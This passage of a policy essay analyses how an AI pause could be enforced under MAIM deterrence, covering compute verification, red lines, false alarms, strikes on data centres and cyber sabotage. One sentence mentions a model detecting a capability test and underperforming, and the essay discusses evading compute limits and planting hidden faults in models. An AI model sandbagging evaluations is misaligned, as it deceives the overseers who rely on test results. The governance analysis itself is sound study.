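Better algorithms are much harder to observe than buildings. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a defector would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale.

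Automated research weakens some of the remaining clues. An AI system that does research has no salary or colleagues, and its owner can copy it freely. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project needs only computing power, and inspectors learn much less from watching human experts.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers these gaps the most substantial problem with MAIM, which works only if each side detects the other's bid for dominance in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, that a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it, and that many scattered laboratories are hard to watch. Spying could also raise tensions, because spies who learn how far a rival has got may also steal its methods. A government with unclear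 evidence would have to choose between waiting, perhaps until too late, and attacking a project that might be harmless.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose quality and low cost surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 2,048 chips. A site of that size would draw about two megawatts, too little for the satellite method to detect reliably, yet the run used over three times the lowest proposed cap. But R1 only brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders. The case shows that outsiders can misjudge a rival's progress by months, which is a much smaller error than overlooking a superintelligence.

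Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. Rivals could lose a few months to confusion and still act in time if the recursion takes a year, but probably not if it takes eight weeks. Arnold also mentions Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Watching for a takeoff that fast would not help, so rivals would have to prevent the recursion from starting.

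### Red lines that are clear, early and detectable

The same difficulty affects the choice of a red line, the act that triggers a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor whether the line is crossed, and both must understand where the line is.

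Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A country could also easily approach the line gradually ("salami slicing"), because each increase in automation may look like ordinary progress. If the line were moved back to the abilities that make automation possible, a foreign government would have to judge those abilities from outside. A model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research, but even its developers cannot predict how much better, and its abilities may keep growing after training.

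*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see them. He would draw the line for a violation much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The ratings below are rough judgements of several possible lines.

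| Red line | Is it clear? | How much time does it leave? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Only partly, since automation grows by degrees | Perhaps months | Hardly |
| A model that passes a test of dangerous abilities | Yes, if both sides accept the test | Perhaps months | Only with access to the model |
| A training run above a compute cap | Yes | More if the cap is low | Rarely without monitors on site |
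| An unregistered cluster of chips | Yes | At least the whole training run | Usually, if it is large and not concealed |
| Unmonitored production of advanced chips | Yes | Probably years | Usually, because few factories can make them |

The earlier lines are easier to check, but they also restrict more activity that is harmless. A state might want more chips for weather forecasting or hospitals, and it will see a rule that applies regardless of purpose as unfair.

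Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and apparently no rival has wanted to test the threshold. Laws rely on words like "reasonable" and still affect behaviour. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before NATO shot it down, but is still more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague. They expect governments to clarify the line through talks or, if talks fail, through early acts of sabotage.

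These examples show that a state can be vague about how much it will tolerate, but in each of them the act is easy to see. A power cut darkens a city, and an aircraft appears on radar. With automated research, a rival may not know where the line is or whether anyone has crossed it. The legal comparison is weaker still, because a court hears evidence before deciding what was reasonable, and no court could do this for two nuclear powers. American threats may also not have protected the power grid, since a rival may have had little reason to attack it in peacetime.

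A vague line probably works best on a cautious government, which will stop well before anywhere the line might be. A government convinced that it can control superintelligence may treat each step that draws no response as permission for the next. And if the response depends on a coalition, any member that wants to avoid the burden of responding can argue that nobody has crossed the line.

### Missed violations and false alarms

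Members can miss a real violation, or they can punish a state that has kept the rules. Arnold imagines the United States preparing sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips, when China is only planning a national cloud-computing service. Both mistakes have been made in Iraq. International inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and missed a secret enrichment programme. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

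Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose intelligence agencies screen 1,000 large computing sites, ten of which hide a violation. If their method catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, it will flag nine of the ten violators but also about 50 of the 990 innocent sites, so only about 15% of the alarms will be real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If p is the share of sites that are cheating, t the chance of flagging a cheat and f the chance of flagging an innocent site, the probability that an alarm is real is

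pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

If the prior probability of a violation is 1% (p = 0.01), and a check flags 90% of violations (t = 0.9) and 5% of compliant cases (f = 0.05), the probability that a flagged case is a violation is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%. A second check helps a great deal if it is equally accurate and fails for unrelated reasons.

| Alarms in a row | Chance that the violation is real | Share of violators flagged every time |
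|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 90% |
| Two | 77% | 81% |
| Three | 98% | 73% |

Requiring more certainty before declaring a violation delays the finding and raises the chance of missing a violation. If each check takes three weeks, three checks done one after another use up more than half of a four-month breakout. The checks also may not be independent, because a good cover story could fool both the satellite analyst and the interviewer.

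How sure a government is after an alarm also depends on what it believed beforehand. A government that already thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating at a particular site will be 89% sure after one alarm. A neutral government that starts at 1% will be 15% sure. Both are reasoning correctly from the same evidence, but the first may want to attack while the second wants more proof. This disagreement could delay a coalition even if all its members are honest.

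How sure a government should be of a violation before it responds depends on the response. Let G be the net good that a response does against a real violator and H the harm it does if the accusation is false. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of a real violation exceeds H/(G + H). To illustrate with invented values, if sanctions have a G of 9 and an H of 1, a government should impose them once it is more than 10% sure, so one alarm is enough. If an attack has a G of 20 and an H of 80, the government should wait until it is more than 80% sure, which takes three alarms. An attack likely to start a nuclear war might do no net good even against a real violator.

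Sanctions imposed by mistake reduce trade for both sides, and the target may retaliate, but members can lift the sanctions and pay compensation. The damage to trust may last longer, as it did after the "Yellow Rain" accusations. A missed violation is especially serious for members who rely on sanctions, because sanctions take so long to work.

A mistaken attack may kill people and destroy equipment worth billions of dollars, and the attacker cannot undo it. Other states would also learn that keeping the rules does not protect them. Missing a violation might be worse if the hidden project succeeds, so a frightened government could attack on weak evidence.

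False alarms weaken deterrence too. In the earlier example, a defector with even odds of finishing faced an 80% chance of punishment, and a penalty of 50 was enough to deter it. Suppose members also punish compliant states 20% of the time by mistake. Cheating now adds only 60 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the penalty needed rises to about 67.

### Checking a rule instead of guessing at intent

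An agreement can make some of these judgements much simpler by requiring members to register every cluster above a certain size. An unregistered cluster is then a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it. China could not explain away a secret stockpile as a cloud-computing project, because it should have declared the project. Ruling out innocent explanations in this way would reduce false alarms. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 15% to 65%.

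*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips do only what their owners report and that the reported work is within the rules. They also have to establish that nobody is using undeclared computing power, either on known chips or at hidden sites. A cheat will choose the easiest route, so the whole system is about as effective as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching misuse of declared chips but a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful cheat will build the hidden cluster and face a 40% chance of being caught.

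Baker and colleagues describe several kinds of monitoring for declared sites that could back each other up. Security features in the chips could record their work, devices on the network cables could check the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the reported work accounts for all the electricity used. Most of this equipment either does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attacker. Inspectors could start with simpler methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing them alongside staff, and compares carrying out an unapproved training run in their presence to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. That may be right for sites inspectors can enter, but it would not help detect training runs elsewhere.

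New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from production to a registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, if this works, members need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards. China would also have to admit inspectors to its factories.

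For detecting secret projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective of the 28 measures he lists. He suggests rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial crime has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010, but a scientist in a closed state would risk much more than a job by informing. The large Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

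Treaty members can also demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them request one at short notice at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because an accusation is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. A pause agreement could make such inspections routine, so that requesting one implied little suspicion. It could also treat a refusal as a violation, so that members would not need to prove what was at the site.

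The response can become stronger as evidence accumulates. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, demanding closer monitoring, pausing the suspect chips and imposing partial penalties. Pausing the chips is especially useful because it halts any violation on them while inspectors look for more evidence. This reduces a violator's head start, though an innocent owner also loses some computing time.

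### A loophole below the limit

Any numerical limit encourages people to stay just under it. The draft treaty from MIRI requires members to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* described how a defector could avoid this by spreading its chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The treaty already bans such a network, but inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to anything larger.

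The institute's solution was to count memory as well as processing power. A training site needs enough memory to hold its share of the work, so the new limit forces the defector to use about five times as many sites and nearly doubles its costs. The defector would then need tens of thousands of sites, technicians would have to visit each one, and every purchase and visit would give inspectors another chance to detect the violation. The longer analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), followed in May.

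MIRI concludes that a defector is highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. The figures come from a simulator that extends published experiments to untested sizes, and MIRI was assessing its own treaty. The argument about technicians is less convincing if the state can choose loyal staff and imprison the rest. But the repair does make cheating slower and more expensive, which gives the other members more time.

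The limits may need to be revised again. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training methods that need less communication between sites make projects harder to detect and to shut down. Treaty drafters would therefore need a way to change the limits quickly without renegotiating the whole agreement each time.

### What inspectors still could not verify

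Satellites become reliable only for sites with more than 600 times as many chips as a 16-chip limit would allow. Members would therefore have to depend on chip records and informants to enforce the limit, and neither can prove that no hidden site exists. The largest gap is chips that disappeared before the agreement began.

Small experiments would still be almost impossible to detect. A team working with eight chips would not have to register them, although its research might be illegal. To stop a defector from using monitored chips to scale up a method it had discovered in secret, Scher suggests reviewing the code for every training run on those chips, but the defector could still use the method on hidden ones.

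Inspectors also cannot establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out, or that the model detected the test and underperformed. And inspectors could not be sure that a state had handed over every copy of a model's weights.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that its proposed monitoring measures might take around a year to put in place. If governments wait to sign a pause agreement until AI is already speeding up its own development, a defector could use that year to finish building the AI the pause was meant to prevent.

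## How much delay sabotage and strikes could buy

If the members of a pause detect a violation in time and agree on what they found, they can try to disable the project, which might end it or only postpone it. A government that wanted a superintelligence badly enough to break the pause may still want one after losing its data centres.

### What a delay is worth

In the defector's calculation, s is the chance of finishing before the other members stop the project. A delay lowers s only if something else might end the project in the meantime. The government might fall, accept a settlement, or grow more afraid of what it is building. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody interferes, and each year of delay brings a fixed chance that it ends for one of these reasons. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern.

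| Length of delay | s if 20% of such projects end each year | s if 50% end each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 45% |
| 3 years | 46% | 11% |
| 5 years | 29% | 3% |

In the earlier example, where success made the defector immune, cutting s from 90% to 10% reduced the penalty needed from 900 to 11. A delay of a little over three years would cut s by that much if half of such projects ended each year. If only a fifth ended each year, the delay would need to be about ten years.

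Enforcers could also use the time, perhaps to finish research on controlling AI or to negotiate the return of inspectors. Negotiation would be much harder if their attack had ended all cooperation.

### A model of strikes on computing power

In 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of how long attacks on computing power would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. Adam Khoja, who defends MAIM, and David Abecassis, who has criticised it, commented on the work.

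The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The attacker picks a level of effective compute, such as the amount needed for superintelligence, and tries to keep the defender below it for as long as possible.

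To estimate when each country would reach that level without an attack, the author started with Romeo Dean's forecast of the world's computing power and used data from Epoch AI to divide it between countries and sites. China's share is about 14%, and the author assumed it would fall to 9% by the time of an attack because the United States would close some of the routes by which China buys, smuggles or rents chips. The author estimated software progress with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute leads to better methods by allowing more experiments and eventually more automated research.

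The author then removed part of a country's compute and calculated how much later it would reach the target.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of the country's compute, starting with the largest data centres, or the factories that make advanced chips | Losing data centres causes little delay. Losing factories causes nearly ten times as much at its peak, but only if the attack comes early. |
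| Medium | Data centres and factories together | The peak is not much higher, but later attacks still work fairly well. |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | The longest delay |

A rough estimate across these scenarios is that strikes would delay superintelligence by one to five years. In the model, no attack made in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Even a single round of strikes would probably involve several dozen sites, and an attacker might have to hit several buildings at each one. The model takes the share of compute destroyed as given, so it does not estimate how many missiles would get through.

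Destroying chip factories works best while most of the chips the defender will need don't yet exist. By the time a model shows alarming abilities, the defender will have installed most of them. An enforcer that attacked early would have to act on a forecast. In the invented example of false alarms, a government needed to be more than 80% sure of a violation before attacking, and a forecast about a system nobody has started to build could hardly make it that sure.

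### Why the losses do not last

A strike on data centres destroys the chips a country already has, but factories keep making more. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. The last column shows how much earlier the country would have had the same amount of compute without the attack.

| Time since the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute after the attack | Lag |
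|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

Within a year the country has more compute than on the day before the attack. The loss of chips soon matters very little, although the country has still lost most of a year's experiments, which the table does not include. Attacking the chip factories would prevent this recovery. But the most important ones are in Taiwan, so China could not cut off American AI companies this way without also attacking Taiwan.

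The defender can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives 90% of it to the leading AI company, which spends it all on research. Suppose this company had a quarter of the country's compute before the attack. The model assumes that 37% of its best compute went to serving customers, which would leave about 16% of the national total for research. If the attack destroys 80% of the country's compute, the company receives 90% of the remaining fifth, or 18% of the original total, which is slightly more than it had for research before.

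In the model, pooling compute nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack, even though that attack destroys factories as well as data centres. After a weaker attack on factories alone, pooling can leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten the US government into creating a single national project that moved faster.

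This part of the result may underestimate the delay an attack would cause. The surviving chips would be of different types and scattered across many sites, making it harder to train one large model on them. Pooling them would also help the government only if it had not already pooled its chips before the attack. A state that broke a pause because it was desperate to win might have given its best laboratory most of the country's chips from the start, leaving few others to replace those destroyed.

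Better methods make up for lost chips too. If efficiency doubled every year, developers could recover from a tenfold loss of compute in 3.3 years without new chips, or in 13 months if it doubled every four months. In practice, recovery would take longer because developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. The model's limit of three years for late attacks comes largely from these efficiency gains, which are very rapid by then because AI systems are doing much of the research.

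Simpler estimates suggest that the lower half of the model's range is reasonable for an attack on data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, which implies about 11 months for a tenfold one. If these conversions are right, even permanently losing 90% of its chips would set a country back by only a year or two. Both estimates describe ordinary competition, however, and may not hold for a country under attack.

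### Why China is worse placed to strike

The model's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. If it attacked the factories in Taiwan, it would also lose the chips it now buys or smuggles from them.

Even a very successful attack would not put China ahead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so losing 90% would leave the two countries roughly equal. The United States could then strike China's data centres, which are fewer, and leave China further behind than before. The high-altitude nuclear explosions on Delaney's escalation ladder would avoid the need to hit many separate targets, and he thinks they might set American AI back by years, but China would have to expect a nuclear response.

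This asymmetry is bad for MAIM, since China is the country more likely to need the threat. Under a pause, the United States could seriously delay a Chinese violator with fewer strikes, but Chinese leaders could not expect to do the same to an American one. They would therefore have good reason to insist on other safeguards before signing.

### Data centres hit in the 2026 war

All these delays assume that the defender keeps racing and that the government pays whatever is needed to keep construction on schedule. The author expects investors and insurers to avoid new data centres after an attack, so the delay would be longer if the government couldn't or wouldn't pay. Even full funding might not be enough, because small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a data centre by years, according to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025).

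Recent strikes on data centres provide some evidence of how quickly they recover. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new campaign against Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike soon afterwards damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, Iran said it targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

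AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" that are supposed to back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which the usual backup plans did not allow for (TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services there as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, and its whole cloud region there went offline.

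In September, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still repairing the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site.

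A few drones and missiles therefore put some data centres out of service for more than six months. That is slower than the quick replacement in the strike model, but AWS had little reason to hurry back into a war zone. A government racing for superintelligence would probably spend more and accept greater danger.

AWS's customers recovered much sooner than its data centers did. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions after the first Bahrain zone was damaged, and that most did so before the second zone failed. An AI company could similarly move to surviving sites, although a large training run needs many more chips than a bank's website does. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* predicted that even a long conflict would not much affect worldwide growth in computing power unless it escalated dramatically.

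A finished AI model could survive a missile strike on a data center because its developer would keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The data that AWS permanently lost was data customers had stored in only one place. An attack after training would still limit how many copies of the model the developer could run, which would slow any research it wanted them to do.

Other owners have started to adapt. Tom's Hardware reports that Emirati officials have hinted at underground data centres and that air defences near the sites are another option. Both would be expensive, but they would make a second attack less effective than the first.

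### How an existing pause would change the estimate

The strike model describes two countries in an open race. Under a pause, an attack on a defector might cause a much longer delay, especially if the agreement limited chip production. In the example where a country lost 90% of its computing power, it recovered within a year because its factories kept making chips. Without new chips, it would stay at a tenth of its former level.

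Sabotage and strikes would buy less delay if the pause had let chips accumulate. The defector would start with a larger stock and, as long as the factories kept running, could replace its losses more quickly.

Members would also know more about what they had to disable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let private owners keep large data centres if monitors could check that the centres did only permitted work. The draft's proponents think that members could find the large sites within days or weeks, but that bringing smaller groups of chips together would take longer. A secret project could not use the monitored chips without a serious risk of discovery, so it might depend on one or two hidden sites, and destroying those could set it back a long way.

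The same records would give each country a list of targets in rival countries. Governments might therefore refuse to register their data centres, particularly if the agreement allowed military enforcement.

If a defector openly withdrew, it could expel the inspectors and seize every data centre on its territory. It would then have the whole national stock, as in the model, and the enforcers would again face several dozen targets.

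The level of AI capability at which members paused would also matter. If they stopped well short of automated AI research, they could attack a defector early, when the delays in the model are longest, and the defector's breach of an agreed limit would be better evidence than a forecast. If they waited until AI systems were doing most of the research, they might delay the defector by three years at most. A ban on research into more efficient methods could extend this delay, but small secret experiments would still gradually reduce it.

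### The limits of cyber sabotage

An enforcer would probably try hacking before missiles, since it can be cheaper, kills fewer people, and leaves more doubt about who was responsible. The strike model doesn't cover hacking, and its author thinks nobody knows how much delay it could cause. Delaney's estimate of a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months includes cyberattacks, but he doesn't say how much they would contribute.

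American AI companies have weaknesses. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a flaw in an Nvidia server that could have let attackers steal or manipulate models. University of Toronto researchers showed that an attack on Nvidia's chips could distort the calculations used in training. Nobody appears to have exploited these flaws before researchers found them.

An attacker that openly exploits a security flaw may get only one chance, because defenders can usually fix the flaw once they learn of it. The attacker can try to stay hidden by doing less damage, but it may then struggle to tell whether the sabotage is working. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training. If they notice the damage, they can return to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since then and the time spent finding the fault.

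The model's author expects defenders to adapt after a few serious attacks, perhaps by disconnecting their most important clusters from outside networks, limiting what each employee knows, and screening staff more carefully. Some companies already take similar precautions. Anthropic reportedly requires several employees to approve any access to its most sensitive weights, according to *America's Endangered AI*. The essay also suggests rerunning a small sample of a model's work on a separate trusted system, which could reveal subtle manipulation at fairly low cost.

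Delaney points out that these defences would themselves slow the American project, because they would take time and money, and might let China catch up. He also thinks China could plant hidden faults in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. If American commanders believed the claim, they might not trust the model with weapons or intelligence, and the United States would gain less from finishing it. A false claim would work only until engineers had checked the model well enough to reassure the commanders, who might never be completely sure.

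AI may also make hacking easier. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese operators had used its models in attacks on about 30 organisations with little human involvement. Such tools could help an attacker find new openings after losing the old ones, but defenders can use them to look for the same flaws.

The best-known act of cyber sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those installed. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread outside the plant, and soon published how it worked.

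Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program differ widely. American officials told David Sanger of *The New York Times* that the cyberattacks had set the program back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in "Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?" (2013) that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the attacks, and that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and later installed thousands more.

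A two-year delay would be a very good result against an AI project, but even three months could be useful. The defector in the earlier example needed four months to finish its model, and the other members were a month too late. A cyberattack in the second month could give them time to agree on a stronger response. They would need to have prepared the attack before the violation, and they could not count on being able to repeat it.

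### Osirak and the fear of a secret programme

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later, so supporters of preventive attack often cite the strike as a success.

But the attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, examined Iraqi sources in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011). She found that Iraq had been exploring nuclear weapons technology without a proper weapons programme, and that the attack led it to start one in secret. Iraq had to switch to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. Although it managed the work badly, it was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

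Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the attack. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so his figures deserve caution, but Braut-Hegghammer's account does not depend on them.

The effect of the attack on Iraq's timetable is still hard to judge. Israel may have delayed a bomb by years if Iraq would otherwise have used Osirak for weapons. But if French technicians and international inspectors would have prevented that, the attack replaced a site they could watch with a hidden programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed eventually ended the programme.

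A target does not always rebuild after an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria had relied on North Korean help and could not easily replace what it had lost. The United States and China have their own engineers and far more money, so either could start again much more easily.

### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at only a few months, while the Pentagon put it at one to two years in July.

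Later American estimates fell between these. Before the attacks, intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The attacks, which used the most destructive conventional bombs in the American arsenal, therefore added about six months.

The delay was short partly because Iran's most valuable material seems to have survived. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Western governments believe most of it is intact, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images later showed regular traffic around an entrance. For an AI project, the equivalent would be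 the weights of a nearly finished model, which can be copied and are much easier to hide than uranium.

The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, had added nothing to the estimate after two months. American and Israeli forces had mostly hit conventional military targets, although Israel also hit some important nuclear sites. In July, American intelligence agencies thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran might still have enough uranium for ten bombs.

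Repeated strikes also wear down the attacker, and the strike model's longest delays require attacks on new data centres month after month. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the war as draining American military stocks and political support. Iran has no nuclear weapons and a much smaller economy than either likely defector, so a similar campaign against China or the United States would drain the attacker far more, even without nuclear retaliation.

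For a pause, the most worrying effect of strikes may be losing inspections. The IAEA had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation, and by November the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A year later, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency could no longer rule out the diversion of nuclear material, though this does not show that Iran is building a bomb.

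Iran declared one enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, but the bombing began that day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports that, 17 months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. Members of a pause who bombed a suspected data centre could similarly lose access to every other site in the country, and would then have to estimate the remaining delay using satellites and spies.

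## Whether a threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival is believable

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. A nuclear-armed great power that broke a pause could respond to an attack on its data centres by destroying the attacker's cities. It will take a threat of attack seriously only if it thinks the state making the threat would rather attack than back down once the pause is broken.

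### Working back from the last choice

The confrontation has five steps:

1. A member starts a forbidden project, which the enforcer either detects or misses.
2. The enforcer threatens to attack unless the project stops.
3. The defector stops or continues.
4. If the defector continues, the enforcer attacks or backs down.
5. If the enforcer attacks, the defector retaliates or yields.

Each side's choice depends on what it expects to happen next, so solving the problem means starting at the fifth step and working backwards. The numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. A state loses 100 if a rival with superintelligence defeats it, and 1,000 if there is a nuclear war.

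Nuclear retaliation would turn the defector's loss of less than 100 into one of 1,000. A calm government would therefore yield, or hit back in some smaller way. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in June 2025 when Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its strategic bombers. But governments under attack are not always calm, and this one might mistake the first missiles for the start of an attempt to disarm it. If the chance of nuclear war after an attack is 2%, that adds 20 to each side's expected loss.

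If the enforcer backs down at the fourth step, the project has a 90% chance of finishing. An effective attack cuts that to 10%, but the enforcer loses 10 from lost trade and conventional reprisals, plus the 20 for the risk of nuclear war. Whether it should attack then depends on how likely it thinks a finished system is to bring about its defeat.

| Chance that a finished system means defeat | Cost of backing down | Cost of attacking | Choice |
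|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 31 | Back down |
| 50% | 45 | 35 | Attack |
| 100% | 90 | 40 | Attack |

Attacking and not attacking are equally bad for an enforcer that sees a 37.5% chance of defeat if it doesn't attack. If its estimate is lower, its threat to attack is a bluff. An enforcer that is certain of defeat would attack unless it put the risk of nuclear war above 7%.

The defector makes its choice at the third step without knowing the enforcer's estimate. A finished system is worth 80 to it, as before, so the project is worth 72 if nobody attacks. If the enforcer attacks, the project is worth 8, and the defector loses 10 from damage and 20 from the risk of nuclear war, for a total of −22. Stopping is worth zero. The defector should therefore stop only if it thinks an attack is more than 77% likely. If it puts the chance at 60%, it will continue even when the enforcer has decided to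 attack, and the two will end up in a fight that neither wanted.

Delaney's odds imply a 42% chance of China delaying American AI by at least six months. He includes cyberattacks and isn't considering a pause, but an American government that shared his view would be well short of the 77% threshold. If public humiliation also made giving way worse by 20 for the defector, it would continue unless it was 98% sure of an attack.

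A defector that fully believes the threat still has a reason to start. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of forbidden projects, and going unnoticed is worth 72 to the defector. If it can stop without penalty when threatened, starting has an expected value of 0.2 × 72 = 14.4. The members could remove this incentive with a penalty of 18 for every project they catch, including those that stop when told to, since the expected penalty would also be 0.8 × 18 = 14.4.

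### Power that shifts too fast to bargain over

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why governments sometimes fail to find it. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. The defector that wrongly guesses 60% has this problem. Another reason is that one side may be unable to make a promise the other can trust.

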